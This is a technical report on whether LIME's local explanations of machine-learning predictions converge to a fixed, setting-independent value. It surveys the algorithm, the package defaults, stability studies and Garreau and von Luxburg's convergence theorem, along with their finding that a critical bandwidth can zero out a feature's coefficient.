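# Whether LIME's explanations are a well-defined function of the model: theory and counterexamples since 2016

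## What LIME computes and what "well defined" means

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains single predictions of a machine-learning model. For example, if a classifier labels a film review as negative, LIME returns a short list of words from the review, each with a number for how much the word raised or lowered the prediction. It computes these numbers without using the model's internals. It randomly alters the review a few thousand times, records the model's output for each altered version, and fits a simple linear model to those outputs, whose coefficients are the numbers in the list.

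Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 papers that had cited LIME by 21 January 2025.

Because the alterations are random, two runs on the same model and the same review can give different numbers. Each run might approximate a fixed quantity that the model determines, or the explanation might depend partly on chance and on the software's settings.

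### The 2016 proposal

The model f takes an input and returns a number. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately. LIME treats the model as a black box, meaning it uses only the model's outputs, so f may be a random forest, a neural network or a remote service whose code the user has never seen. The instance, written ξ, is the single input whose prediction LIME explains.

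Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations that people can read, which rules out a list of a thousand weights. They also wanted each explanation to be locally faithful, meaning that it must match "how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". They did not require faithfulness everywhere, since a feature that matters across a whole dataset may be irrelevant to one case, and vice versa. The hope is that even a highly nonlinear function is roughly linear near a given instance.

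They wrote the aim as an optimisation problem. Among all readable models g, pick the one that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L measures how badly g imitates f, π says how much each point counts given its distance from ξ, and Ω is a charge for complexity, such as a cap on the number of words. The vicinity enters this formula only through π, and the user chooses π. So "locally faithful" always means faithful relative to some chosen neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues have no theory of which neighbourhood is the right one; in their simulated experiments they tuned LIME's parameters by cross-validation.

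Ribeiro and colleagues discuss the randomness in one sentence, where they call the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the fit weights samples by proximity. They offer no proof, and their reason is weaker than it sounds. Small weights stop distant samples from dominating the fit, but they also reduce the effective number of samples, which makes the regression noisier.

They were more guarded about faithfulness. If f is highly non-linear even close to ξ, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The features used in the explanation may also be unable to express what the model does. For example, no list of image patches can account for a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". Their evidence for faithfulness came from models whose reasoning they already knew. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction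 used more than ten words. They then had LIME pick ten words per review from 15,000 altered versions, and counted how many of the words the model had used were among them. Recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both datasets. This is decent evidence that LIME finds the words a sparse model uses, but it doesn't show whether the coefficients on those words are right or would be the same in a second run.

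### The algorithm

The example sentence "I hate this movie", from a post in the authors' code repository (mirrored on uithub), is short enough to follow through every step.

LIME first builds interpretable features, which are 0/1 variables z₁, …, z_d that show which parts of the instance an altered version keeps. For text there is one per distinct word, so here d = 4 and the unaltered sentence is (1, 1, 1, 1). The model may use different features, such as word embeddings, but the explanation uses only the presence or absence of words.

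Next, LIME draws n perturbed samples. Each sample pairs a row of zeros and ones with the altered input it represents. For example, (1, 0, 1, 1) represents "I this movie". LIME then runs f on every altered input and stores the outputs.

Each perturbed sample gets a weight

π = exp(−D² / 2ν²),

where D is its distance from the instance and ν, the bandwidth, controls how fast the weight falls with distance. With the package's settings for text, a version of the four-word sentence with one word missing gets a weight of about 0.87. With two words missing it gets 0.50, with three 0.14, and the empty text gets 0.0003.

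Now comes the fit. LIME looks for the intercept β₀ and coefficients β₁, …, β_d that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²,

where i runs over the n samples and xᵢ is the i-th altered input. The first part is an ordinary weighted least-squares error. The second is a ridge penalty, a term that pulls the coefficients towards zero, with strength λ. The fitted linear model is the surrogate, and its coefficients after n samples, written β̂ₙ, are the coefficients of the run. They are random because the samples are.

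Finally, LIME sorts the coefficients by absolute value and shows them, largest first. If the user wants fewer coefficients than there are features, LIME selects which features to include before the fit.

For images, the interpretable features are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and dropping a patch means painting over it. A number in a table, such as a patient's age, has no "absent" state, so LIME uses bins instead. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the default procedure. LIME divides each column's range into bins at the quantiles of a training set. The variable zⱼ is 1 when the sample's value lies in the same bin as the instance's value, and 0 otherwise. To make a perturbed sample, LIME picks a bin for every column and then draws a value inside it from a truncated Gaussian with the mean and spread of the training data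 in that bin. It samples each column separately, so the samples lose any correlation between columns in the data. Distance counts only changes of bin, so a sample just across a bin boundary from ξ counts as further away than one at the far end of the same bin as ξ.

### What the package does by default

Later analyses study the official LIME Python package, so its defaults matter. The uithub mirror contains the text and image code, and Hugging Face's *lime tabular* is a copy of the module for tables. The package's official reference lists default arguments that match those in the code. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Lime* index page, last synced in May 2025, the repository had not changed since 25 July 2024.

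| Setting | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| zⱼ = 1 | value in the same bin as ξ (four quartile bins) | word kept | patch kept |
| zⱼ = 0 | value from another bin | all occurrences of the word deleted | patch filled with its mean colour |
| Sampling rule | one bin per column, with the bin's frequency in the training data | number of deletions uniform from 1 to d, then a random set of that size | a fair coin for each patch |
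| Perturbed samples n | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance D | Euclidean, on the 0/1 variables | cosine, times 100 | cosine |
| Bandwidth ν | 0.75·√d | 25 | 0.25 |
| Ridge penalty λ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficients returned | 10 | 10 | all |

Feature selection defaults to "auto". If the explanation is limited to six features or fewer, this setting adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. If the limit is higher, it fits a ridge regression on all features and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The default limit for tables and text is ten, so they use the ridge regression, unless the input has ten features or fewer, in which case LIME keeps them all. In all three versions, the first sample is the unperturbed instance.

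The code differs from the 2016 paper in several ways. Ribeiro and colleagues selected features with the Lasso, a regression that sets some coefficients exactly to zero; the package keeps that only as an option. They greyed out image patches, where the code uses each patch's own mean colour, and they suggested Euclidean distance for images, where the code uses cosine. Their weight was exp(−D²/σ²), without the code's factor of 2 in the denominator, so the same bandwidth gives a different neighbourhood in the paper and in the code. The text and image bandwidths appear to differ by a factor of 100 but are equivalent, because the text distance is also multiplied by 100. Garreau and von Luxburg misstate the default bandwidth for tabular data with d columns as √(0.75d), when the code has 0.75·√d. For ten columns, that is 2.74 instead of 2.37. The error doesn't affect their theorem, which covers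 any positive bandwidth.

The tabular default is also much less local than the method's name suggests. A sample that differs from ξ in every column is as distant as possible, with D² = d. With ν = 0.75·√d, its weight is exp(−8/9), about 0.41 times the weight of ξ itself, however many columns there are. The repository's roadmap lists better ways to sample around a data point, and better alternatives to binning, as things still to work out.

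For images, explanations can also vary because the package picks a random seed for the algorithm that cuts the image into patches, unless the user fixes one. Two runs may then use different patches as features, even before LIME fits any coefficients.

In this report, "settings" means everything the user or the package chooses: bins, patches, replacement values, sampling rule, bandwidth, penalty and feature selection.

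### Three questions

A function is well defined if it assigns exactly one output to each input. One run of LIME is not a well-defined function of the model and the instance, because its output also depends on the random draws. One test in the package's own suite, as mirrored on uithub, explains the same newsgroup post twice, with random seeds 10 and 20, and fails if the two explanations are equal. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but the explanation still depends on an arbitrary choice, because no property of f makes seed 10 a better choice than seed 20.

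So if LIME estimates something fixed, that something has to lie behind the individual runs. Three separate questions arise about it.

1. Does the output settle? Hold the model, the instance and all settings fixed and let n grow. Do the coefficients of a run approach one particular vector?
2. Does the settled value depend on the model alone, or also on the settings?
3. Does the settled value describe the model correctly near ξ?

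The fixed vector in the first question is the limit explanation, written β^f. There is a natural candidate for it. Replace the sum over n samples in the fit by an average over everything the sampling rule could produce, and let β^f be the coefficients that minimise

E[π (f(x) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zⱼ)²],

where E is the expected value over a random perturbed sample x with its 0/1 row z and weight π. The penalty drops out, since λ stays at 1 while the error term grows in proportion to n. That a run of LIME really does approach such a vector needed a proof, and the first one dates from January 2020.

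A yes to the first question does not imply a yes to the second. The sampling rule is inside the expected value and the bandwidth is inside π, so changing either can move the minimum. Different settings may each have a limit, and those limits may differ. A yes to the second question does not imply a yes to the third either. A method that returns zero for every feature of every model converges immediately and does not depend on any setting, but its output is useless as a description of the model.

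Writers on LIME often call all of these matters "instability". Knab and colleagues define their "stability issue" as variation due to small changes in the input, the perturbation process, the sampling, repeated runs or the underlying model. This definition covers at least two different problems. Sampling instability is disagreement between runs on the same model, instance and settings, and more samples should remove it if the output converges. Input instability is a large change in the explanation after a small change in the instance. More samples may not reduce it, because β^f itself may jump. The large change may even be correct, if f jumps too.

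### Two features and a product

The smallest case that distinguishes the questions has two on/off features and the model f = z₁z₂, which outputs 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. The sampling rule picks each of the four combinations equally often, and the weight shrinks by a factor w for each feature that is off.

| z₁ | z₂ | f | weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | w |
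| 0 | 1 | 0 | w |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | w² |

The instance is (1, 1), and the first case is a run with only three samples and no penalty. If the samples are three different combinations, they determine the surrogate completely, because exactly one plane passes through any three of these points, whatever the weights. If (0, 0) is the missing combination, both coefficients are 1. If (0, 1) is missing, they are 0 and 1; if (1, 0) is missing, they are 1 and 0; and if (1, 1) is missing, both are 0. In this extreme case of sampling instability, four users could get four incompatible explanations of the same two-feature model.

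As n grows, each combination comes to make up a quarter of the samples, and the fit approaches the one that minimises the weighted error over the four rows of the table. The two features play the same role, so they share one coefficient b. With intercept a, the quantity to minimise is

(1 − a − 2b)² + 2w(a + b)² + w²a².

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives 1 − a − 2b = w(a + b). Putting this into the condition for a gives a + b = −wa, so b = −(1 + w)a. Substituting back gives a = −1/(1 + w)² and b = 1/(1 + w). If q = 1/(1 + w), the intercept is −q² and both coefficients are q.

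The output converges for every w above zero, so the answer to the first question is yes. But its limit, q, depends on w. For the same model, both coefficients are 0.5 with equal weights (w = 1), 2/3 at w = 0.5, and 0.91 at w = 0.1, and they approach 1 as w goes to 0. In the tabular version, w is exp(−1/(2ν²)), so w = 0.5 corresponds to a bandwidth ν of about 0.85. The code's default bandwidth for two columns, 1.06, gives coefficients of 0.61. A bandwidth of √(0.75d) would give 0.58.

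The coefficients also depend on the sampling rule. If each feature stays on with probability 1/4, as it does with four equally likely bins, the same calculation gives 1/(1 + 3w), and the equal-weight coefficients fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

If f = 2z₁ + z₂ instead, the surrogate can copy the model exactly, with coefficients 2 and 1 and intercept 0. The error is then zero in every row whatever the weights, so the limit is (2, 1) at every bandwidth. Without a penalty, even a small run returns these coefficients exactly, as long as it contains three different combinations of z₁ and z₂. The bandwidth therefore does not affect the limit for models that are linear in the interpretable features. It matters for the product because a linear surrogate must misrepresent the interaction between z₁ and z₂ somewhere, and the weights determine where.

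Changing the bandwidth can reverse the sign of a coefficient. For f = z₁z₂ − 0.6z₁, the coefficient of z₁ in the limit is q − 0.6, which is −0.1 with equal weights and about +0.07 at w = 0.5. Two users with different bandwidths can therefore disagree about whether the feature counts for or against the prediction, even if neither has made a mistake or drawn an unlucky sample. The documentation of ELI5, a different Python package with its own version of LIME, warns users that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations.

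For f = z₁z₂, no pair of coefficients correctly predicts the output after every removal from (1, 1), so whether an explanation of this model is correct near ξ depends on which removals count as near. Coefficients of 1, the limit for very small w, correctly give a drop from 1 to 0 when either feature is removed. But a post in LIME's own repository also reads coefficients jointly. For a newsgroup message with a predicted probability of 0.57, it subtracts the coefficients of two words, 0.14 and 0.12, to predict about 0.31 once both are removed. Read this way, coefficients of 1 give an output of −1 when both features are removed, while the true output is 0. The equal-weight coefficients of 0.5 give the correct output for that double removal but the wrong one for each single removal.

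## Repeated runs that disagree, 2018–2020

An early measurement of LIME's instability compared neighbouring inputs and not repeated runs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They took an instance ξ, searched a small box around it for another input ξ′, and looked for the largest value of

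‖e(ξ) − e(ξ′)‖ / ‖ξ − ξ′‖,

where e is the vector of numbers in the explanation. This ratio estimates a local Lipschitz constant, which says how steeply the explanation can change near ξ. The box reached 0.1 from ξ in each direction, and the search could compute only 40 LIME explanations per instance because each one is slow.

On a toy dataset with two features, LIME's explanations of a linear classifier barely changed between neighbouring points, while those of a small neural network changed a lot. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then computed the ratio for random forests trained on standard tabular datasets and for a network that classifies handwritten digits. When they added slight noise to a digit, the network's probability for its chosen class hardly moved, but LIME highlighted very different patches. All the methods they tried on digits were sensitive to such changes, and LIME was the most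 sensitive. Part of LIME's sensitivity may arise because it divides each noisy copy into patches afresh.

### Why the two instabilities are different faults

The ratio measures input instability, and a high value need not be an error. For the model f(x) = |x|, the best local explanation is a slope of −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right, so two inputs on either side of zero should get opposite explanations however close they are. The ratio has no upper bound there, although the explanations are correct and involve no chance. Random forests are built from steps, so we should expect some abrupt changes in their explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether an explanation should be robust when the model isn't depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model wants to see its quirks, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data wants the features that the model uses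 consistently.

Sampling instability is disagreement between runs on the same input, so only the random draws can cause it. It bears directly on whether LIME estimates something fixed, because if runs kept disagreeing at every sample size, the explanations would have no limit. Explanations can change steeply between neighbouring inputs whether or not a limit exists.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not report fixing LIME's random seed, so their ratio of explanation change to input distance may include sampling noise. Suppose two runs on the same instance typically differ by 0.02. Two inputs 0.01 apart would then show a ratio of about 2 even if their limit explanations were identical, and a search for the largest ratio would favour such pairs. With LIME's default binning of tabular data, inputs that share all their bins have identical limit explanations, so any difference between their explanations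 is noise.

The 2022 review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* calls agreement on identical inputs "consistency" and agreement on similar inputs "continuity", and lists correctness separately. The 2025 review *Unifying VXAI* keeps these terms and notes that few authors explicitly consider consistency.

### Running LIME again on the same input

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) reran LIME on fixed inputs. They name three sources of uncertainty: random sampling, the choice of parameters such as sample size and sampling proximity (how widely the samples spread around the instance), and variation across data points in how credible the explanations make the model look.

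To study sampling and proximity, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset with a known structure. A decision tree that splits on three of eight features divides the data into six groups. Within each group, a different linear rule with three active features sets the label. They trained a random forest on these data, took one point from each group, ran LIME 100 times on each point and counted how often each feature made the top three. The selection varied from run to run. In three of the six groups, LIME mostly chose the features that separate the groups over those that matter inside the group. When they cut the standard deviation of the samples to a tenth for one of these points, LIME found the three local features.

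The variation over 100 runs comes from random sampling, while the change after narrowing the samples comes from the settings. Neither the wide nor the narrow setting gives a clearly wrong answer. A wide neighbourhood crosses the tree's splits, so the splitting features do matter there. Also, the "true" local features come from the rule that generated the data, which the forest LIME was explaining may not have learned.

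Their evidence on variation across data points comes from newsgroup posts about electronics and cryptography, which a simple classifier sorted with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME chose the same three words in every run, including "crypto". For another, it chose words with no evident connection to the topic. This may not be a fault in LIME, since a classifier can be accurate overall and still rely on irrelevant words in some posts.

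Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, put a number on the disagreement. They ran LIME ten times on one randomly chosen patient from each of three medical datasets, for two kinds of model. They compared the lists of selected features by Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of features that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five features that share four have a distance of 33%. The averages were:

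| Dataset | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9.43% | 57.95% |
| Liver disease | 17.87% | 55.00% |
| Hepatitis | 16.46% | 39.04% |

LIME used its default of 5,000 samples per run, and there were still large disagreements. But each figure comes from a single patient, and the distance ignores the size of the coefficients. If several features have nearly equal coefficients around the cut-off, tiny changes can swap them in and out of the list.

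In *LIME and Sampling*, a chapter of a 2020 online book, Gruber used the R version of LIME to measure how much the coefficients varied between runs. He explained ten data points ten times each at increasing sample sizes, on house prices and on bicycle rentals, and found that the standard deviation of the coefficients fell steadily as the samples grew. The variation also depended on the model: coefficients for a linear regression hardly varied over 100 runs, while those for a decision tree varied widely. For a boosted-tree model, the coefficients became less stable as Gruber added trees, until the extra trees stopped reducing the training error.

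LIME's explanations of text also depend on sample size. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) explained unchanged documents with 1,000 to 7,000 samples and compared the results with an explanation from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 82% and 84% on two datasets and 71.5% on IMDB film reviews, where small changes in the number of samples still altered the explanation considerably below 4,000. They criticise an earlier study of altered texts for using only 500 samples, which made LIME look much less stable than it is at its default. Their comparison does not entirely isolate the effect of random sampling, because the ridge penalty stays fixed and so shrinks the coefficients more when there are few samples.

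These results are what we would expect if the coefficients were converging, but they don't prove it. The spread across runs could shrink as the sample size grows while the average keeps changing.

### Removing the randomness

Zafar and Khan's remedy, DLIME (Deterministic LIME), uses no random samples. It groups the training data by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. It then finds the training point nearest to the instance and fits the linear model to all training points in that point's cluster. None of these steps involves chance, so the Jaccard distance over ten runs was zero in all six cases.

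DLIME's zero was guaranteed in advance. LIME with a fixed seed would also score zero, which would not show that its explanation was right. That depends on whether the linear model fits f near the instance, which Zafar and Khan did not measure. There is reason to doubt the fit, because they used two clusters for every dataset, so the "neighbourhood" of a patient could be half of the training data or more. The hepatitis data had only 80 usable records, of which 64 went into training, so each cluster held fewer than 64 points, compared with LIME's 5,000. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that small datasets may make the local fit less accurate. DLIME's explanation also depends on which patients happened to be in the training set, so it is still affected by chance in data collection.

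Other researchers kept the random sampling and tried to detect when it caused trouble. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, define two indices over m repeated runs, each of which selects p features. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares the selected features. If F_a is the set chosen in run a, then

VSI = 100 × the average of |F_a ∩ F_b| / p over all pairs of runs.

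For example, if three runs select {age, income}, {age, income} and {age, debt}, one pair of runs shares both features and the other two pairs share one each, so the VSI is about 67.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how closely a feature's coefficients agree across repeated runs. For each run that selected the feature, it puts a 95% confidence interval around the coefficient, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using a standard error formula for weighted ridge regression. It then calculates the percentage of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap and averages this percentage over all the features.

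A high CSI means that the runs differ no more than the formula predicts, but their coefficients may still be far apart. Noisier coefficients have wider intervals, so if the intervals had the right width, those of two independent runs would overlap about 99% of the time, whether each run used fifty samples or five million.

Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a boosted-tree model of credit risk built from 56,311 Italian loan records. For one applicant, ten LIME runs agreed well under one choice of bandwidth and penalty but badly under another. The researchers say the stable explanation makes financial sense because its top features are a credit score and the number of months with unpaid instalments. That shows the explanation is plausible, but a plausible explanation may not describe the model. They acknowledge that the indices are limited, since LIME "may still return explanations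 not really close to the Machine Learning model".

Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. The researchers call the explanations trustworthy because they agreed across runs and across the two defendants. But the runs would also agree if LIME's settings distorted all of them in the same way.

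A less stable method can also give more accurate explanations. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME with two other methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to provide a reference explanation. LIME was the least robust of the three, but its explanations were the closest to the reference.

### Trading stability against fit

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, tried to control both fit and stability through the bandwidth. They measured fit by R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. On a toy model with one input, increasing the bandwidth lowered R² but raised stability, as measured by CSI. In OptiLIME, the user therefore sets a minimum fit, such as R² = 0.9, and the method searches for the largest bandwidth that achieves it, on the assumption that this gives the most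 stable explanation at that fit.

Fit worsens as the neighbourhood widens because a straight line usually approximates a curve worse over a longer stretch. The gain in stability is less certain. Visani and colleagues rely on a textbook result that regression coefficients are more precise when the inputs are more spread out, but that result assumes the size of the errors stays fixed. In LIME the only error is the surrogate's misfit. If f is smooth, this misfit grows as the neighbourhood widens, which makes the coefficients less precise.

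Their index also exaggerates the effect. Its standard error formula divides the weighted squared error by the total number of samples, including those with almost no weight. If only 1% of the samples have real weight, the intervals come out roughly ten times too narrow, and CSI falls for that reason alone. Still, the trade-off does occur in some cases. Gruber's plots of a wavy model also show that a wider kernel brings repeated runs closer together but makes the explanations less local.

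OptiLIME can choose a different bandwidth for each explanation, so its explanations lack a common scale. Visani and colleagues applied it to a mortality risk model built from medical data on 14,407 people, and it chose a somewhat wider bandwidth for a 65-year-old than for a 49-year-old. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for the older person and by 0.79 for the younger. Some of that gap may come from the different neighbourhoods and not from how the model treats age. The user also chooses the minimum R², so the explanation still depends on a setting.

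In the same work, Visani and colleagues recommend dropping LIME's default ridge penalty. At small bandwidths, the samples have so little total weight that the penalty dominates the fit and pushes the coefficients towards zero. Repeated runs would then agree closely on an explanation that contains almost no information about f.

Later methods, among them S-LIME and GLIME, went back to the sampling itself to make runs agree.

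### No proven target

By the end of 2019, researchers had counted disagreements between runs and found a way to suppress them, but nobody had shown that there was a value for the runs to agree on. The stability indices published in January 2020 still presuppose such a value. Their formula contains a vector of "true" coefficients, which Visani and colleagues interpret as the best linear approximation of f near the instance. The formula comes from a setting where the data follow a linear rule plus random noise. In LIME, the model's outputs have no noise and f is usually not linear, so "best" has no meaning until someone specifies the sampling rule and the weights. The law of large numbers made it plausible that the coefficients would settle once these were fixed, but nobody had proved this for LIME's own procedure or worked out the limit. That same month, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) published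 what they call the first theoretical analysis of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*.

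## The first convergence proof, January 2020

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear model and a simplified version of tabular LIME, the coefficients of a run converge as the number of samples grows. They also derived a formula for the limit, which let them check how the limit depends on the bandwidth and how well it describes the model.

### The simplified setting

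The model is

f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b.

The slope a_j is f's partial derivative with respect to x_j, which is how much f changes per unit of x_j with the other inputs fixed. The slopes are the same everywhere, so f is about the easiest model to explain with LIME.

Each perturbed sample comes from a Gaussian with mean μ_j in column j and the same standard deviation σ in every column. The bins are the exact quartiles of that Gaussian, whereas the package estimates quartiles from training data. The four bins are therefore equally likely, so picking a bin at random and drawing a value inside it is equivalent to drawing from the Gaussian.

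Garreau and von Luxburg use the package's weight formula, except that D is the ordinary distance between the sample and the instance. They regard this distance as a smoothed version of the package's count of bin changes. They also set the ridge penalty to zero and keep all d features in the surrogate.

The surrogate's inputs are still only the 0/1 bin variables z_j. This makes even a linear f hard to copy, because f changes within a bin while z_j stays at 1. A surrogate fitted to x itself would reproduce a linear f exactly at every bandwidth.

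### Why the coefficients settle

Take a single feature z first. The surrogate is β₀ + β₁z, and LIME picks the two coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error. At the minimum both derivatives are zero, which gives two equations:

β₀ · avg(π) + β₁ · avg(πz) = avg(πf)

β₀ · avg(πz) + β₁ · avg(πz) = avg(πzf)

Here "avg" is the average over the n samples, and πz appears twice in the second line because z² = z for a 0/1 variable. With d features there are d + 1 such equations. In matrix form they are

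Σ̂β̂ₙ = Γ̂,

where Σ̂ is the table of averages on the left and Γ̂ the list of averages on the right. The model's outputs enter only through Γ̂.

The rest of the argument takes three steps.

1. Every entry of Σ̂ and Γ̂ is an average over independent samples. By the law of large numbers, each one approaches its expected value as n grows. Call the tables of expected values Σ and Γ.
2. If Σ is invertible, the equations Σβ = Γ have exactly one solution, Σ⁻¹Γ.
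3. Small changes in an invertible matrix cause only small changes in its inverse. So as Σ̂ approaches Σ and Γ̂ approaches Γ, the coefficients β̂ₙ = Σ̂⁻¹Γ̂ approach Σ⁻¹Γ.

That vector is the limit explanation β^f.

Σ is invertible unless the features are redundant. For example, if two features always switch on and off together, the samples don't determine how to divide the credit between them, and infinitely many surrogates fit equally well. This can't happen in the simplified setting, because the columns vary independently and each z_j takes both values.

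The three steps work for any bounded f, not just a linear one, and don't require Gaussian samples, provided the settings and the list of features stay fixed and Σ is invertible. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2022) states this result for images, with bounded f and no penalty. A fixed ridge penalty doesn't change the limit, and *GLIME* (2023) uses the same argument with one included.

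The existence of a limit follows easily from textbook facts about averages and matrices. But this short argument doesn't give the value of the limit or show how many samples a run needs to get close to it. Most of the work in *Explaining the Explainer* goes into those two problems.

### The formula for a linear model

The weights favour samples near ξ. Multiplying the Gaussian density of the samples by the Gaussian weight gives another Gaussian, up to a constant. In column j its mean and variance are

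μ̃_j = (ν²μ_j + σ²ξ_j)/(ν² + σ²) and σ̃² = ν²σ²/(ν² + σ²).

The paper's main text omits the square on σ̃, but its proofs use the version given here. The centre μ̃_j lies between the data mean μ_j and the instance value ξ_j. A smaller bandwidth moves it towards ξ_j, and a larger one moves it towards μ_j.

Let q₋ and q₊ be the lower and upper edges of the bin that contains ξ_j. The formula uses two quantities for each feature:

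- α_j is the probability that a draw from the reweighted Gaussian lands in this bin.
- θ_j = (σ̃/√(2π)) · [exp(−(q₊ − μ̃_j)²/2σ̃²) − exp(−(q₋ − μ̃_j)²/2σ̃²)]. This compares the height of the reweighted Gaussian at the two edges, and it is negative when the lower edge is closer to the centre μ̃_j.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper then gives the limit explanation as

β_j = −a_jθ_j / (α_j(1 − α_j)),

with intercept β₀ = f(μ̃) + Σ_j a_jθ_j/(1 − α_j). The expected values in Σ and Γ are Gaussian integrals that have exact solutions, and because the columns are independent, Σ has a simple enough structure to invert by hand.

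The formula is easier to read in another form. The average of x_j inside the bin, under the reweighted Gaussian, is μ̃_j − θ_j/α_j. The average outside the bin is μ̃_j + θ_j/(1 − α_j). Subtracting the second from the first gives −θ_j/(α_j(1 − α_j)), which is exactly the multiplier of a_j in the theorem. So

β_j = a_j × (average of x_j inside the bin − average of x_j outside it).

The coefficient is therefore the difference in f due to x_j between a typical nearby point in the instance's bin and a typical nearby point outside it. The other features do not contribute because their averages are the same in both groups.

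For example, take μ = 0, σ = 1, ν = 1, a slope of 10 and an instance with ξ₁ = 1. The instance is in the top bin, which starts at 0.674. The reweighted Gaussian is centred at 0.5 and has 40% of its mass in this bin. The average of x₁ is 1.18 inside the bin and 0.04 outside it, so the coefficient is about 11.4.

### Equal slopes, unequal coefficients

Each coefficient is proportional to the matching partial derivative, a_j, because a_j multiplies the rest of the formula. If f never uses a feature, a_j = 0, so the feature's coefficient is zero in the limit.

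Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with ten input features of which only x₁ and x₂ affect the output. They ran LIME 20 times with 10,000 samples and ν = 1. The coefficients clustered around the predicted values of about 11.4 for x₁, about −4.1 for x₂, and zero for the other eight. In a second test, on a linear model of Boston house prices with 13 features, the coefficients from 20 runs with only 1,000 samples each also clustered around the predictions.

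The first test also shows that, although each coefficient is proportional to its slope, the multiplier differs between features. The two slopes have the same size, yet the first coefficient is almost three times the size of the second. The multiplier is about 1.14 for x₁ and 0.41 for x₂ because it depends on where the instance lies in each column. If the slope of x₂ were −20, its coefficient would be −8.2, and LIME would still list x₁ first although f is twice as sensitive to x₂.

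The multiplier can also be negative. If ξ_j is in the lowest bin, the average inside the bin is always below the average outside it, so a feature with a positive slope gets a negative coefficient. This is reasonable if the user reads the coefficient as the effect of being in that bin, but not if they read its sign as the sign of the derivative. For example, if a model's risk score rises with age, being young should lower the score.

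Wang, Ragodos and colleagues report in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) that people commonly interpret LIME's coefficients as approximate local marginal effects, meaning the slopes of f near the instance. When LIME bins the features, that interpretation is wrong even for a linear model with unlimited samples. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against putting much weight on the size of the coefficients.

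### How fast the coefficients settle

Theorem 3.1 also bounds the distance between one run and the limit. With probability at least 1 − η, the distance is at most a constant times √(log(1/η)/n). Quadrupling the number of samples, n, therefore halves the bound.

The constant can be very large because the required n grows with the inverse square of the average sample weight, which halves with every two extra features when ν = σ. In the ten-feature test, if σ was 1, the detailed version of the theorem requires more than 10¹⁶ samples to guarantee an error below 1 with 95% probability, although the actual runs came close with 10,000. Garreau and von Luxburg say they did not try to optimise how the constants depend on the number of features, since their aim was to describe what happens for large n.

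One lemma behind the rate is also false as stated. For a constant model f = b, it implies that Γ̂ has no sampling error, but the random weights still make Γ̂ vary. Shifting f to have mean zero at the start repairs the proof, because adding a constant to f changes only the intercept of the fit. The repair changes the constants but not the 1/√n rate.

### A bandwidth that hides a feature

A coefficient can be zero even though f uses the feature. By the formula, this happens when θ_j = 0, which requires the reweighted Gaussian to be equally high at both edges of the bin. A Gaussian is symmetric, so its centre must then be at the midpoint of the bin, m_j = (q₋ + q₊)/2. Setting μ̃_j equal to m_j and solving for the bandwidth gives

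ν² = σ²(ξ_j − m_j)/(m_j − μ_j).

This is the critical bandwidth. It exists only if the right-hand side is positive, so the midpoint of the bin must lie between the mean of the data and the instance. At this bandwidth, the average of x_j is the same inside and outside the bin, so the surrogate's coefficient on z_j is zero.

With quartile bins, the two outer bins extend to infinity and have no midpoint, so features with values there never vanish. In the two inner bins, a feature has a critical bandwidth if its value is between 0.337σ and 0.674σ from the mean. About 24% of values drawn from the Gaussian are in that range, so an instance with ten features has a 93% chance of containing at least one that vanishes at some bandwidth. In this setting, the critical bandwidth is always smaller than σ, so a user can avoid the problem by keeping ν at σ or above, but the explanation will be less local.

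Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect by repeating the test on f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ν = 0.53 instead of 1. The coefficient of x₂ dropped to zero, while that of x₁ stayed clearly nonzero. A user would conclude from this explanation that the model ignores x₂.

The formula also shows that the coefficient changes sign at the critical bandwidth. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, a feature has a critical bandwidth of 0.53 if its value in the instance is 0.432. For a slope of −10, its limit coefficient is:

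| Bandwidth ν | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| unlimited (equal weights) | −4.3 |
| 1 | −1.8 |
| 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.3 | +1.5 |

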